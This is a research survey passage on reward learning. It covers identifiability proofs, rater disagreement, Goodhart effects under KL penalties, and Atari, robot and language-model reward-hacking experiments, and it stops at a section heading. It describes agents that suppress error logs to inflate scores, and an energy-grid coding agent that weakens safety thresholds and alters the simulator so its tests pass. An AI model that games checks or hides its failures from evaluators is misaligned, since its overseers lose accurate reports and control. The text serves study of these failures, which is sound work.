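Even if amplification or debate provided a perfectly accurate reward, the trained policy could still behave badly. Leike and colleagues call this problem the reward-result gap, the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent seems to pursue, judging by its behaviour. The gap may arise because training stops too early, rewards are too rare to learn from, the agent never tries the actions that would have earned more, or conditions change after training. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, similarly separates the accuracy of the feedback from the prevention of deceptive or disastrous behaviour in the reward model and the agent.

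In the contract example, suppose every penalty clause in the training files has the heading "Penalties". A policy that counts headings earns the same perfect reward as one that recognises the clause. The two differ only when a new file uses another heading. This also affects the induction argument, because agent k−1 must assist reliably on the new material that agent k produces, and a correct reward during its own training does not guarantee that. Leike and colleagues suggest that developers may need to adjust the reward to an agent's weaknesses, for instance to steer it away from unsafe situations, even if the reward then describes the user's intentions less exactly.

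In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind separates the problem of getting a good signal from the problem of using it to build a system that behaves well. For the first problem, it proposes "amplified oversight", which aims for a signal as good as one from a human overseer who understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect. AI systems help uncover those reasons, and developers reduce questions that are too hard to supervise to ones that they "hypothesize can be supervised". A separate part of the plan, robust training, addresses the second problem.

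In an undated talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a stricter aim, which he credited partly to a collaborator at Anthropic. He wanted any answer that people rely on to rest ultimately on steps that let a person fully understand why it is correct, so that people would have to defer very little to the model. He hoped to achieve this through debates between AI systems with a human moderator. But this aim would exclude the kind of answer that worried Barnes and Christiano, which an expert has good reason to believe but cannot justify in steps that other people can check.

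## Proofs about what feedback can and cannot determine

The induction argument for recursive reward modelling and Bowman's aim for debate both assume that people's judgements contain enough information to determine what they want. Researchers can examine this assumption by proving theorems. They posit a true reward, specify what the feedback reveals about it, and work out what a learner could recover or how a trained policy would behave. The conclusions are certain, but they apply only to people and tasks that match the set-up.

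### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning in an easy setting, where an observer knows the environment and watches an agent that never makes a mistake. Even then, many rewards explain the agent's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which behaviour is best. Much of the rest disappears if the observer can watch the agent act optimally in enough different environments.

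One ambiguity that survives is potential-based shaping, the kind of bonus that the CoastRunners targets failed to be. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell gave its general form. A move from state s to state s′ earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the value assigned to a state and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Let Φ be 0 for a hall and 10 for a kitchen, with γ at 0.9. Walking into the kitchen earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Walking back earns 0 − 10 = −10, which shrinks to −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing. Over a whole run, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any bonus that lacks this form changes the best policy in some environment.

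An observer of optimal behaviour therefore can't tell whether a robot is rewarded for being in the kitchen or only for what it cooks there. This ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only to choose actions, but it makes the reward a poor guide to what anyone values.

In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to several kinds of feedback, asking for each which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. Even comparisons made without mistakes give surprisingly little information. Suppose one person values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 10, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. Both rank the outcomes identically, so their comparisons match. But suppose each can have either the middle outcome or a gamble with an even chance of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average to both, so the first person should take it over a middle outcome worth 1,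 while the second should choose the middle outcome, worth 9.

A learner can get the missing information from people's mistakes if those mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The first person would pick the worse of the two lower outcomes 27 per cent of the time and almost never confuse the upper two, while the second would show the reverse pattern. With enough noisy comparisons, the learner can recover every reward gap between outcomes, but not the additive constant.

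An ambiguity in the rewards that is harmless during training can matter later. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal chances, and nothing else leads to either. Rewards of 4 for X and 0 for Y average 2, and so do rewards of 0 for X and 4 for Y, so we can't tell from behaviour which rewards are right. If the chance of X later rises to 90 per cent, the averages become 3.6 and 0.4, and training a policy on the wrong rewards will greatly overvalue or undervalue the action.

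### Telling goals from mistakes

All these results assume a known link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and error. The observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation and has to work out both R and p.

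Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner always turns that reward into that behaviour. Someone who sets an alarm for six and sleeps until eight may have wanted to get up and failed. Perhaps they enjoy setting alarms and ignoring them, and planned perfectly. Or perhaps they wanted to oversleep, set the alarm thinking it would help, and overslept by accident. More observation can't settle which explanation is right, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

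A related result shows the practical risk in terms of regret, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best possible return. For any policy a machine follows, there is a reward that fits the person's behaviour and under which that policy has at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

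- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action they in fact take, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases needs a longer program than any of these. An account in which the person has the opposite goals and plans in the opposite way is about the same length. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first theorem. It depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code.

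The usual reply is that modest assumptions about people may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some assumptions are needed, and call them normative because observation alone can't supply them. They add that people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people choose what is better for them more than half the time rules out the mirror image. Other researchers have assumed a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated its strength together with the person's preferences. Using the Bradley-Terry formula also means assuming something about people's errors, namely that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

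The reply seems right about extreme assumptions. Nobody who trains a chat assistant needs to consider whether labellers want the opposite of what they choose. But less extreme assumptions remain in doubt. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two answers 60 per cent of the time even when the content is the same. They may value the fuller wording, or they may mistake length for effort. Standard reward learning treats this preference as something labellers value, and no further comparisons of the same kind could show that it is a mistake.

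### Raters who want different things

Reward models usually learn from many people's judgements. Suppose 60 per cent of raters value answer A at 1, 40 per cent value it at −10, everyone values answer B at 0, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it about 0.41 higher than B. But A's average value to the raters is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, which is lower than B's average of 0.

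*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses such cases as hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

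With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned scores provably rank answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This is because the fitted model has to match each answer's overall win rate, and a higher win rate requires a higher score.

Borda count can give the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In one of their examples, A, B and C have average values of 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats each of the others in 60 per cent of comparisons, and B beats C in 90 per cent. If an option's comparison with itself counts as half a win, A's Borda count is about 0.57 and B's is 0.60. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A has the highest average value.

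No method that sees only comparisons can always rank options correctly by their average value to raters. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. B wins half its comparisons with A in both populations, so the method must give the same ranking in both, and that ranking will be wrong in at least one.

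Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, the learned scores rank answers by their average value if the variation among raters has the same distribution for every answer and is independent from one answer to the next. Random inattention might produce variation like this, but the Pell Grant example doesn't fit, because opinions divide sharply over one kind of answer. The average also isn't always the right target, since giving full weight to strong feelings could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome. Borda count also lets raters gain influence by misreporting their preferences, a problem familiar from elections.

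To detect hidden context, they trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested these models on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25.1 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts, designed to get around a model's safety training. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Using the average of the range instead raised the rate of harmful preferences to 32.1 per cent. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed answers. The method did not recover the raters' average values, which the theorem shows is impossible without further assumptions.

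### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In the Pell Grant case, the raters know something that the reward model doesn't. In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and judges the agent by the average value of what might have happened.

Suppose a software task is worth 10 if the program works and 0 if it fails, and the evaluator sees only an error log. A clean log makes the evaluator 90 per cent confident of success, so the evaluator scores it 9, and scores a log with errors 0. A careful agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and lets its errors appear, so its work is worth 8 on average but scores 7.2. A second agent succeeds only 60 per cent of the time but suppresses every error message. Its work is worth 6 on average but always scores 9, so training on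 these scores favours the second agent.

The general result follows from an identity. For any policy,

average score = average true value + overestimation − underestimation,

where overestimation is the average amount by which the evaluator scores outcomes too high, and underestimation is the average amount by which the evaluator scores them too low. For the second agent this is 6 + 3.6 − 0.6 = 9. Now compare the policy with the highest average score to the policy with the highest true value. If the first has a lower true value, its score can be as high only if the evaluator overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make good work more visible. A careful agent that spent 0.5 of the value of each success on proving that the program works would lower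 its true average from 8 to 7.6 and raise its score from 7.2 to 7.6.

Lang and colleagues prove that a learner sometimes can't work out what the evaluator values, even if it knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and corrects for them. If an evaluator who sees a clean log is always 90 per cent confident that the task succeeded, they will score it 9 whether they value a success at 10 and a hidden failure at 0, or value both at 9. The learner therefore can't tell from the evaluator's judgements whether hidden failures are bad.

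The example depends on the evaluator continuing to trust clean logs whatever the agent does. An evaluator who knew how often the second agent's clean logs hid failures would give them a 6, and the average error would be zero. With online feedback, evaluators can learn this rate, but only if they eventually find out what happened. Experiments have since measured how often trained models mislead people.

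### Small errors under strong optimisation

If some error in the reward is unavoidable, it matters how much harm that error does. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues called two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy would be safe to optimise in the sense that raising its value could never lower the true reward.

Almost no such proxies exist. In the earlier example, where the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, a proxy that scores them 0, 9 and 10 ranks them correctly. But a policy that chooses evenly at random between the best and worst outcomes averages 5 on both scales. Switching from that policy to the middle outcome raises the proxy from 5 to 9 and lowers the true reward from 5 to 1. Because policies can mix outcomes in any proportion, any difference in relative spacing produces a conflict somewhere. In *Revisiting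 Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result as a very restrictive condition, under which two nontrivial unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically. The only exception is a trivial reward, which treats every policy as equally good.

This theorem covers every possible policy and counts any loss, however small. When there are only a few policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist, as with the three outcomes when mixtures are not allowed. The theorem therefore shows that agreement on the order of outcomes guarantees little, but it doesn't estimate how much a particular training run will lose.

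Lukas Fluri and colleagues studied a more practical guarantee. Developers check that a reward model is accurate on average over some set of data, and hope that a policy trained with it will do well. Suppose a reward model correctly scores every answer but one at 0.5, and scores the remaining answer, which is worthless, at 1. If that answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data, the average error is 0.0001, but a policy that fully optimises the model will always give that answer.

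Fluri and colleagues prove that, if the data cover every possible action, a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret. But the error may have to be smaller than the frequency of the rarest action. A language model can write so many different answers that no feasible test could show that the error is this small. Also, for any fixed level of average error, a reward model can have an error that low on some data distributions and still lead to a bad policy.

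In this example, a KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. Suppose the starting policy gives the worthless answer 1 time in 10,000. The optimal penalised policy gives it about 1.5 per cent of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.1, and 69 per cent of the time when β is 0.05. A developer who doesn't know the size of the reward model's worst errors can't tell which values of β are safe.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that in some cases no penalty is strong enough. The proxy reward can be written as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for instance, one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy can leave 99.9 per cent of its behaviour unchanged and draw the remaining 0.1 per cent from those answers. Errors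 above a million average two million, so the policy's average proxy reward rises by about 2,000. The KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or about 0.03. Almost all the policy's answers are as good as before, but no better, and the gain in proxy reward consists entirely of error. Drawing less often on still rarer answers can increase the gain and reduce the divergence at the same time.

The same manoeuvre fails when errors follow a normal distribution, whose tails are light. Aouad and colleagues prove that when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves a KL divergence of K can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). Applied to errors with σ at 1, a divergence of 0.03 could raise the average error by no more than about 0.24. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty leads to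 higher true reward.

Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed case is more a warning about possible future rewards than a description of current ones. The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true quality is more doubtful, because answers that the model overrates tend to share some feature, such as confident phrasing, that may also make them worse. A finite reward model also can't give unlimited scores, so a strong enough penalty will always limit the damage, though perhaps only by preventing useful learning as well.

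### When caution works

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a learner can succeed despite such errors if it accounts for its uncertainty. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, with unknown weights, and that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The error in the standard estimate of the weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, but only for differences between answers that are compared in the data.

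Suppose that A is the best of three options and that C's true score is one point lower. People have compared A with B a million times but C with A only once. C has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the standard estimate puts C above A, and a policy that picks the highest score always chooses C. The expected loss is 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind the standard method loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has.

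Their remedy is pessimism, which means the learner scores each answer by the lowest reward still plausible given the data. C gets a low score because almost nothing is known about it. The resulting policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This requires a coverage condition, roughly that the comparisons include enough answers like those the best policy would give, because a pessimistic learner would have missed C if it had been the best answer.

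Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty Ouyang and colleagues used can serve as a form of pessimism, since it also discourages unfamiliar answers. It is a crude form because it penalises answers that are rare under the starting policy, even if labellers have judged them often. The theorem also relies on fixed features, whereas real reward models learn their features during training. More importantly, it assumes that there is one true reward and that raters err only at random. Pessimism protects against errors from too little data, not systematic ones, so a pessimistic learner with unlimited data will still converge on the Borda ranking if raters disagree, and on the misled evaluator's scores if the log hides failures.

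### How much information a safe reward needs

A policy's regret doesn't determine whether the policy makes things better or worse than they would have been without it. Fluri and colleagues use a normalised version of regret, which divides a policy's shortfall from the best possible value by the difference between the best and worst possible values. If the best possible value is 100 and the worst is −100, a policy that achieves 40 has a normalised regret of 0.3. That policy is an improvement if the world would have reached 10 without it, and a loss if the world would have reached 60.

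Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore measure harm relative to the value of not deploying the agent. The lower end of their scale is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a city in Minecraft being replaced by random blocks. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it loses at least a fraction η of the difference between these two values. In a small grid world where the values are 7.8 and 0, any policy that achieves 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one-half. The definition is about harm that arises as a by-product of pursuing some other goal; a malicious agent could do much worse than zero.

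The same researchers use an earlier version of this idea to prove a lower bound on the information a safe reward must contain. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a designer gives a proxy reward for outcomes to an agent that understands its environment completely and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. For the true value to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

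(1/p) × D(V ‖ q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number q is slightly above the average true value the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q.

With V at 0.5 and q at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison has two possible results, so it supplies at most one bit, and the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, the designer would need at least 4 billion. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The reward has to identify a safe outcome whatever the environment turns out to be, which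 takes something like a list of contingency plans.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to cause comparable harm, since it could hardly get a code change accepted.

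The bound depends on how the values of different outcomes are related. Its basic form assumes they are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. A second theorem allows outcomes to fall into groups with the same value, and replaces p with the chance of reaching a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But a broad group such as "the grid keeps supplying power safely" might be attainable in nearly every environment. If p is 0.9, the bound in the earlier example falls from 4 million bits to 4.4 bits. The amount of information a safe reward needs therefore depends on how finely people's values divide up the possible outcomes, which the theorem does not specify.

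The proof also requires a proxy that depends on the environment only through the true reward. Online feedback breaks this condition because people judge outcomes that the agent has shown to be attainable. The designer therefore no longer needs a plan for every contingency. Online feedback offers less protection against outcomes that are irreversible the first time they happen.

A final theorem from the same paper supports limiting optimisation. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy reward combined with some strength of KL penalty does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The only condition is that the policies that look equally good in advance are sometimes not equally good in fact. This is an existence result, so it doesn't show that a developer's actual proxy is one of the useful ones, or how to find the right strength. Aouad and colleagues go further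 by deriving how the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons and testing this law on language models.

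## Experiments on games and simulated robots with a hidden score

Proofs can show that a flawed reward may cause bad behaviour, but not how much it will hurt performance in a given training run. Researchers first measured this in video games and simulated robots, where they could hide the built-in score from the agent during training and use it afterwards as the true reward.

To hide the score, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the part of the Atari screen that shows it, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a driving game. They also withheld the signals an agent normally gets when it loses a life or reaches the end of a game, because those signals reveal something about the task. They changed the robot tasks so that falling over lowered the hidden score instead of ending the attempt, and the agent had to learn from comparisons that falling was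 bad.

Some of the comparisons came from people, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Others came from a program that read the hidden score and picked whichever clip had earned more. This synthetic labeller answered instantly and made no mistakes, so bad labels could not explain its failures. If an agent did worse with human labels, the cause had to be people's errors, uneven labelling, or a difference between what people wanted and what the score measured.

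### The 2017 experiments

Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. They then watched pairs of 1- to 2-second clips and chose the one in which better things happened. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

Three neural networks learned to predict these choices under the Bradley-Terry model, each from a different random resampling of the comparisons. All three included the 10 per cent allowance for random answers. The agent's reward was the average of their rescaled outputs. To choose the next clips to show, the algorithm drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. Labelling continued throughout training at a falling rate, while the agent learned from the latest version of the reward.

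With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the real score in eight simulated robot tasks, which included running, swimming and balancing a pole. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than agents that received the real score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually led to reward. On most tasks, a human comparison was at least half as useful as a synthetic one, and at best equally useful. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked clearly better. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The built-in score contained a similar bonus, but it helped less.

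The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to training on the real score, but in Breakout and Space Invaders it never caught up. Human comparisons usually did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. The results with human labels come from a single run per task, so small differences between them mean little.

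The researchers also taught behaviours for which no score existed. They used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright. They used 800 to teach another robot to run on one leg. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

Later work greatly reduced the labelling needed. In *PEBBLE* (2021), the agent first practises a wide range of movements without any feedback, so that even the earliest clips are worth comparing. The method rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Hopper learned a backflip this way from 50 comparisons.

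The evidence for choosing queries by disagreement is weaker. Christiano and colleagues found that it worsened performance on some tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found it no better than choosing at random. In *PEBBLE*'s experiments, it helped on a four-legged walking task but not on two simpler ones.

### Labels from the start of training only

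Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed. Agents on the robot tasks did worse when the synthetic labeller compared single frames instead of clips, and they would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from clips. The most revealing test removed online feedback by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, so the reward model was never trained on judgements of the agent's later behaviour.

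In Pong, each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle. Without online feedback, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons were all correct because they came from the synthetic labeller, but the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

If a reward model for Pong has learned that missing the ball is bad, but not that getting it past the opponent is good, it predicts the same reward for an agent that wins every point and one that rallies forever. Training then does not favour the winner. A likely cause is that a beginner misses often and scores rarely, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good. Clips from later play would have supplied that evidence. The researchers concluded that feedback generally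 has to continue during training. Developers of language models later also faced the question of whether to keep collecting feedback as training proceeds.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues extended the method to nine Atari games, including three chosen because random exploration makes almost no progress in them. Their agents first imitated an expert's play, then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. The comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or less than 1 per cent.

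They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed.

Most of the reward models trained on synthetic labels followed the real score well over stretches of 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues think this made the models exploitable in games where the timing of rewards matters. If a model gives reward slightly too early, for example when a character approaches a treasure, an agent can approach and retreat indefinitely without picking it up. Skalse and colleagues later proved that error-free comparisons also reveal little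 about the size of rewards.

Online feedback closed such loopholes. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, the labeller saw clips of it and preferred the alternatives, so the next version of the reward model no longer gave it a high reward. The researchers still saw temporary drops in the game score, especially when labels were noisy, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. The good results of 2017 and 2018 therefore depended on continued correction, and a reward model that had trained one agent well could still fail when used to train another.

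### New agents on old rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole study, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, to the frozen-model test, which took up half a page of the 2018 paper. They argue that if a learned reward cannot train a new agent, the method has taught one agent a behaviour but has not really found a reward function. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse a reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

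Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 2,000 synthetic comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of labelling, so that its total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more practice, the original agent performed better but the new agents performed worse. Each setting had 10 reward models and 5 new agents per model, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

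The researchers suspect that the choice of clips causes the effect. When the original agent trains for longer, most clips show it running well. A new agent starts by flailing, and the reward model was trained on few clips of the stages between flailing and running. This explanation fits the data, but they present it as a hypothesis. The effect did not appear in a small grid world.

A second grid world had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, so a single reward model could wrongly give some of that room's squares a high reward. Some new agents headed for those squares and earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the average was less likely to contain an extreme error. Averaging made almost no difference to the original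 agents, so testing only those agents, as is usual, would not have revealed the problem.

Retraining does not always fail. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new agents on a two-legged walking task usually did slightly worse than the originals. On a four-legged task with a standard reward model, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the amount of feedback. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that failure is more likely when the reward model can mistake irrelevant features for the goal, when labels are noisy, and when observations leave out part of the situation.

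Some researchers now look for exploits deliberately. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a hand-written reward, then collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. A neural network learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons. The correction mainly lowers the reward for whatever the agent exploited, and the cycle repeats. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

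### Harder search and camera-based rewards

A learned reward can also fail when the same agent searches harder for a high score. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested a planner that starts from a competent policy. At each step, it generates 256 variations on the policy's plan, scores them with a learned reward, and acts on a weighted average of them. Searching harder means putting more weight on the highest-scoring plans.

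In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. The competent policy alone succeeded in all 10 runs. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores, and a reward model trained on these comparisons correctly predicted 97 per cent of those it had not trained on. With hard search against this model, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

The trouble came from 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose labelled all 300 pairs using the hidden score, hard search opened the drawer in 6 runs out of 10. It did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random, but it never succeeded when they left out the 55 close pairs. A planner chooses among plans that are nearly alike, so it depends on the distinctions that people find hardest to make. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to this problem. Another reward model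 for the same task correctly predicted 88 per cent of held-out comparisons, yet its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true values.

These experiments support the 2017 finding about online feedback. With 500 synthetic comparisons of existing data, hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. When half of the 500 came from the planner's own behaviour, it succeeded in 8 of 10, and the average true return rose from 504 to 834. The case for ensembles is weaker than the grid world suggested. With a penalty subtracted for disagreement among five reward models, the planner succeeded in all 10 runs with synthetic labels, but in only 1 of 10 with human labels. Models trained on the same labels tend to share mistakes, which disagreement can't be used to detect. Harder search also helped on one task, opening a window, regardless of the number of labels.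 Most of the results are based on only 10 runs, and the two researchers supplied the human labels for the arm tasks.

A hidden score that counts only successes can give false reassurance, because one kind of failure can become more common even as the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that judges camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials.

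Most failed attempts achieve little and get a low score, but opening the wrong drawer scores higher because it looks like progress. Training therefore replaced some low-scoring failures with successes and others with wrong-drawer failures. Reward hacking showed up as a falling game score in the Atari experiments, but here the success rate rose, so the problem was visible only in a separate count of wrong-drawer failures.

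### When the score is not what people want

The design treats the built-in score as the intended objective, which is sometimes a poor assumption. In *PEBBLE*, a simulated walker earned the maximum hand-written score while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons meant to correct this, it walked on both legs. The hidden score could not measure the improvement because the walker had already earned the maximum.

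In other cases, human feedback was a worse guide than the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators in Montezuma's Revenge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. Annotators also made clear mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons, which mattered little in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers could tell from the hidden score that human labels had led to worse play, but they had to examine the clips and the rules of the game to work out why.

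Online feedback may also be harder to use outside games and simulators. A clip of Pong shows nearly everything a labeller needs to know. The agent can act only inside the game, so it has no practical way to influence the labeller or alter the stored reward. A failed run wastes only computing time, so it does little harm if an exploit becomes common before anyone corrects it. None of this holds for an agent that manages a company's network, where damage may be hidden or permanent.

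Such an agent would also have no game score to compare with its predicted reward. In Hero, the frozen reward model's predictions rose steadily as play got worse. Without the score, this rise would have looked like successful training until somebody watched the agent play and noticed the problem.

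## Experiments on language models with a stand-in for the human judge

A chat assistant's answers have no built-in score like the one in an Atari game. Paying people to judge the answers throughout training would require a very large number of judgements, because the differences are often small and hard to measure precisely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a large reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward.

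The gold model first labels pairs of answers, always marking the one it scores higher as better. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels as it would from human ones. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and track both scores. They don't use the gold score to train the policy, so that score gives an independent check on whether the policy is improving.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs and set a tenth of them aside for testing. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and all had already learned to imitate human-written answers.

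### The rise and fall of the gold reward

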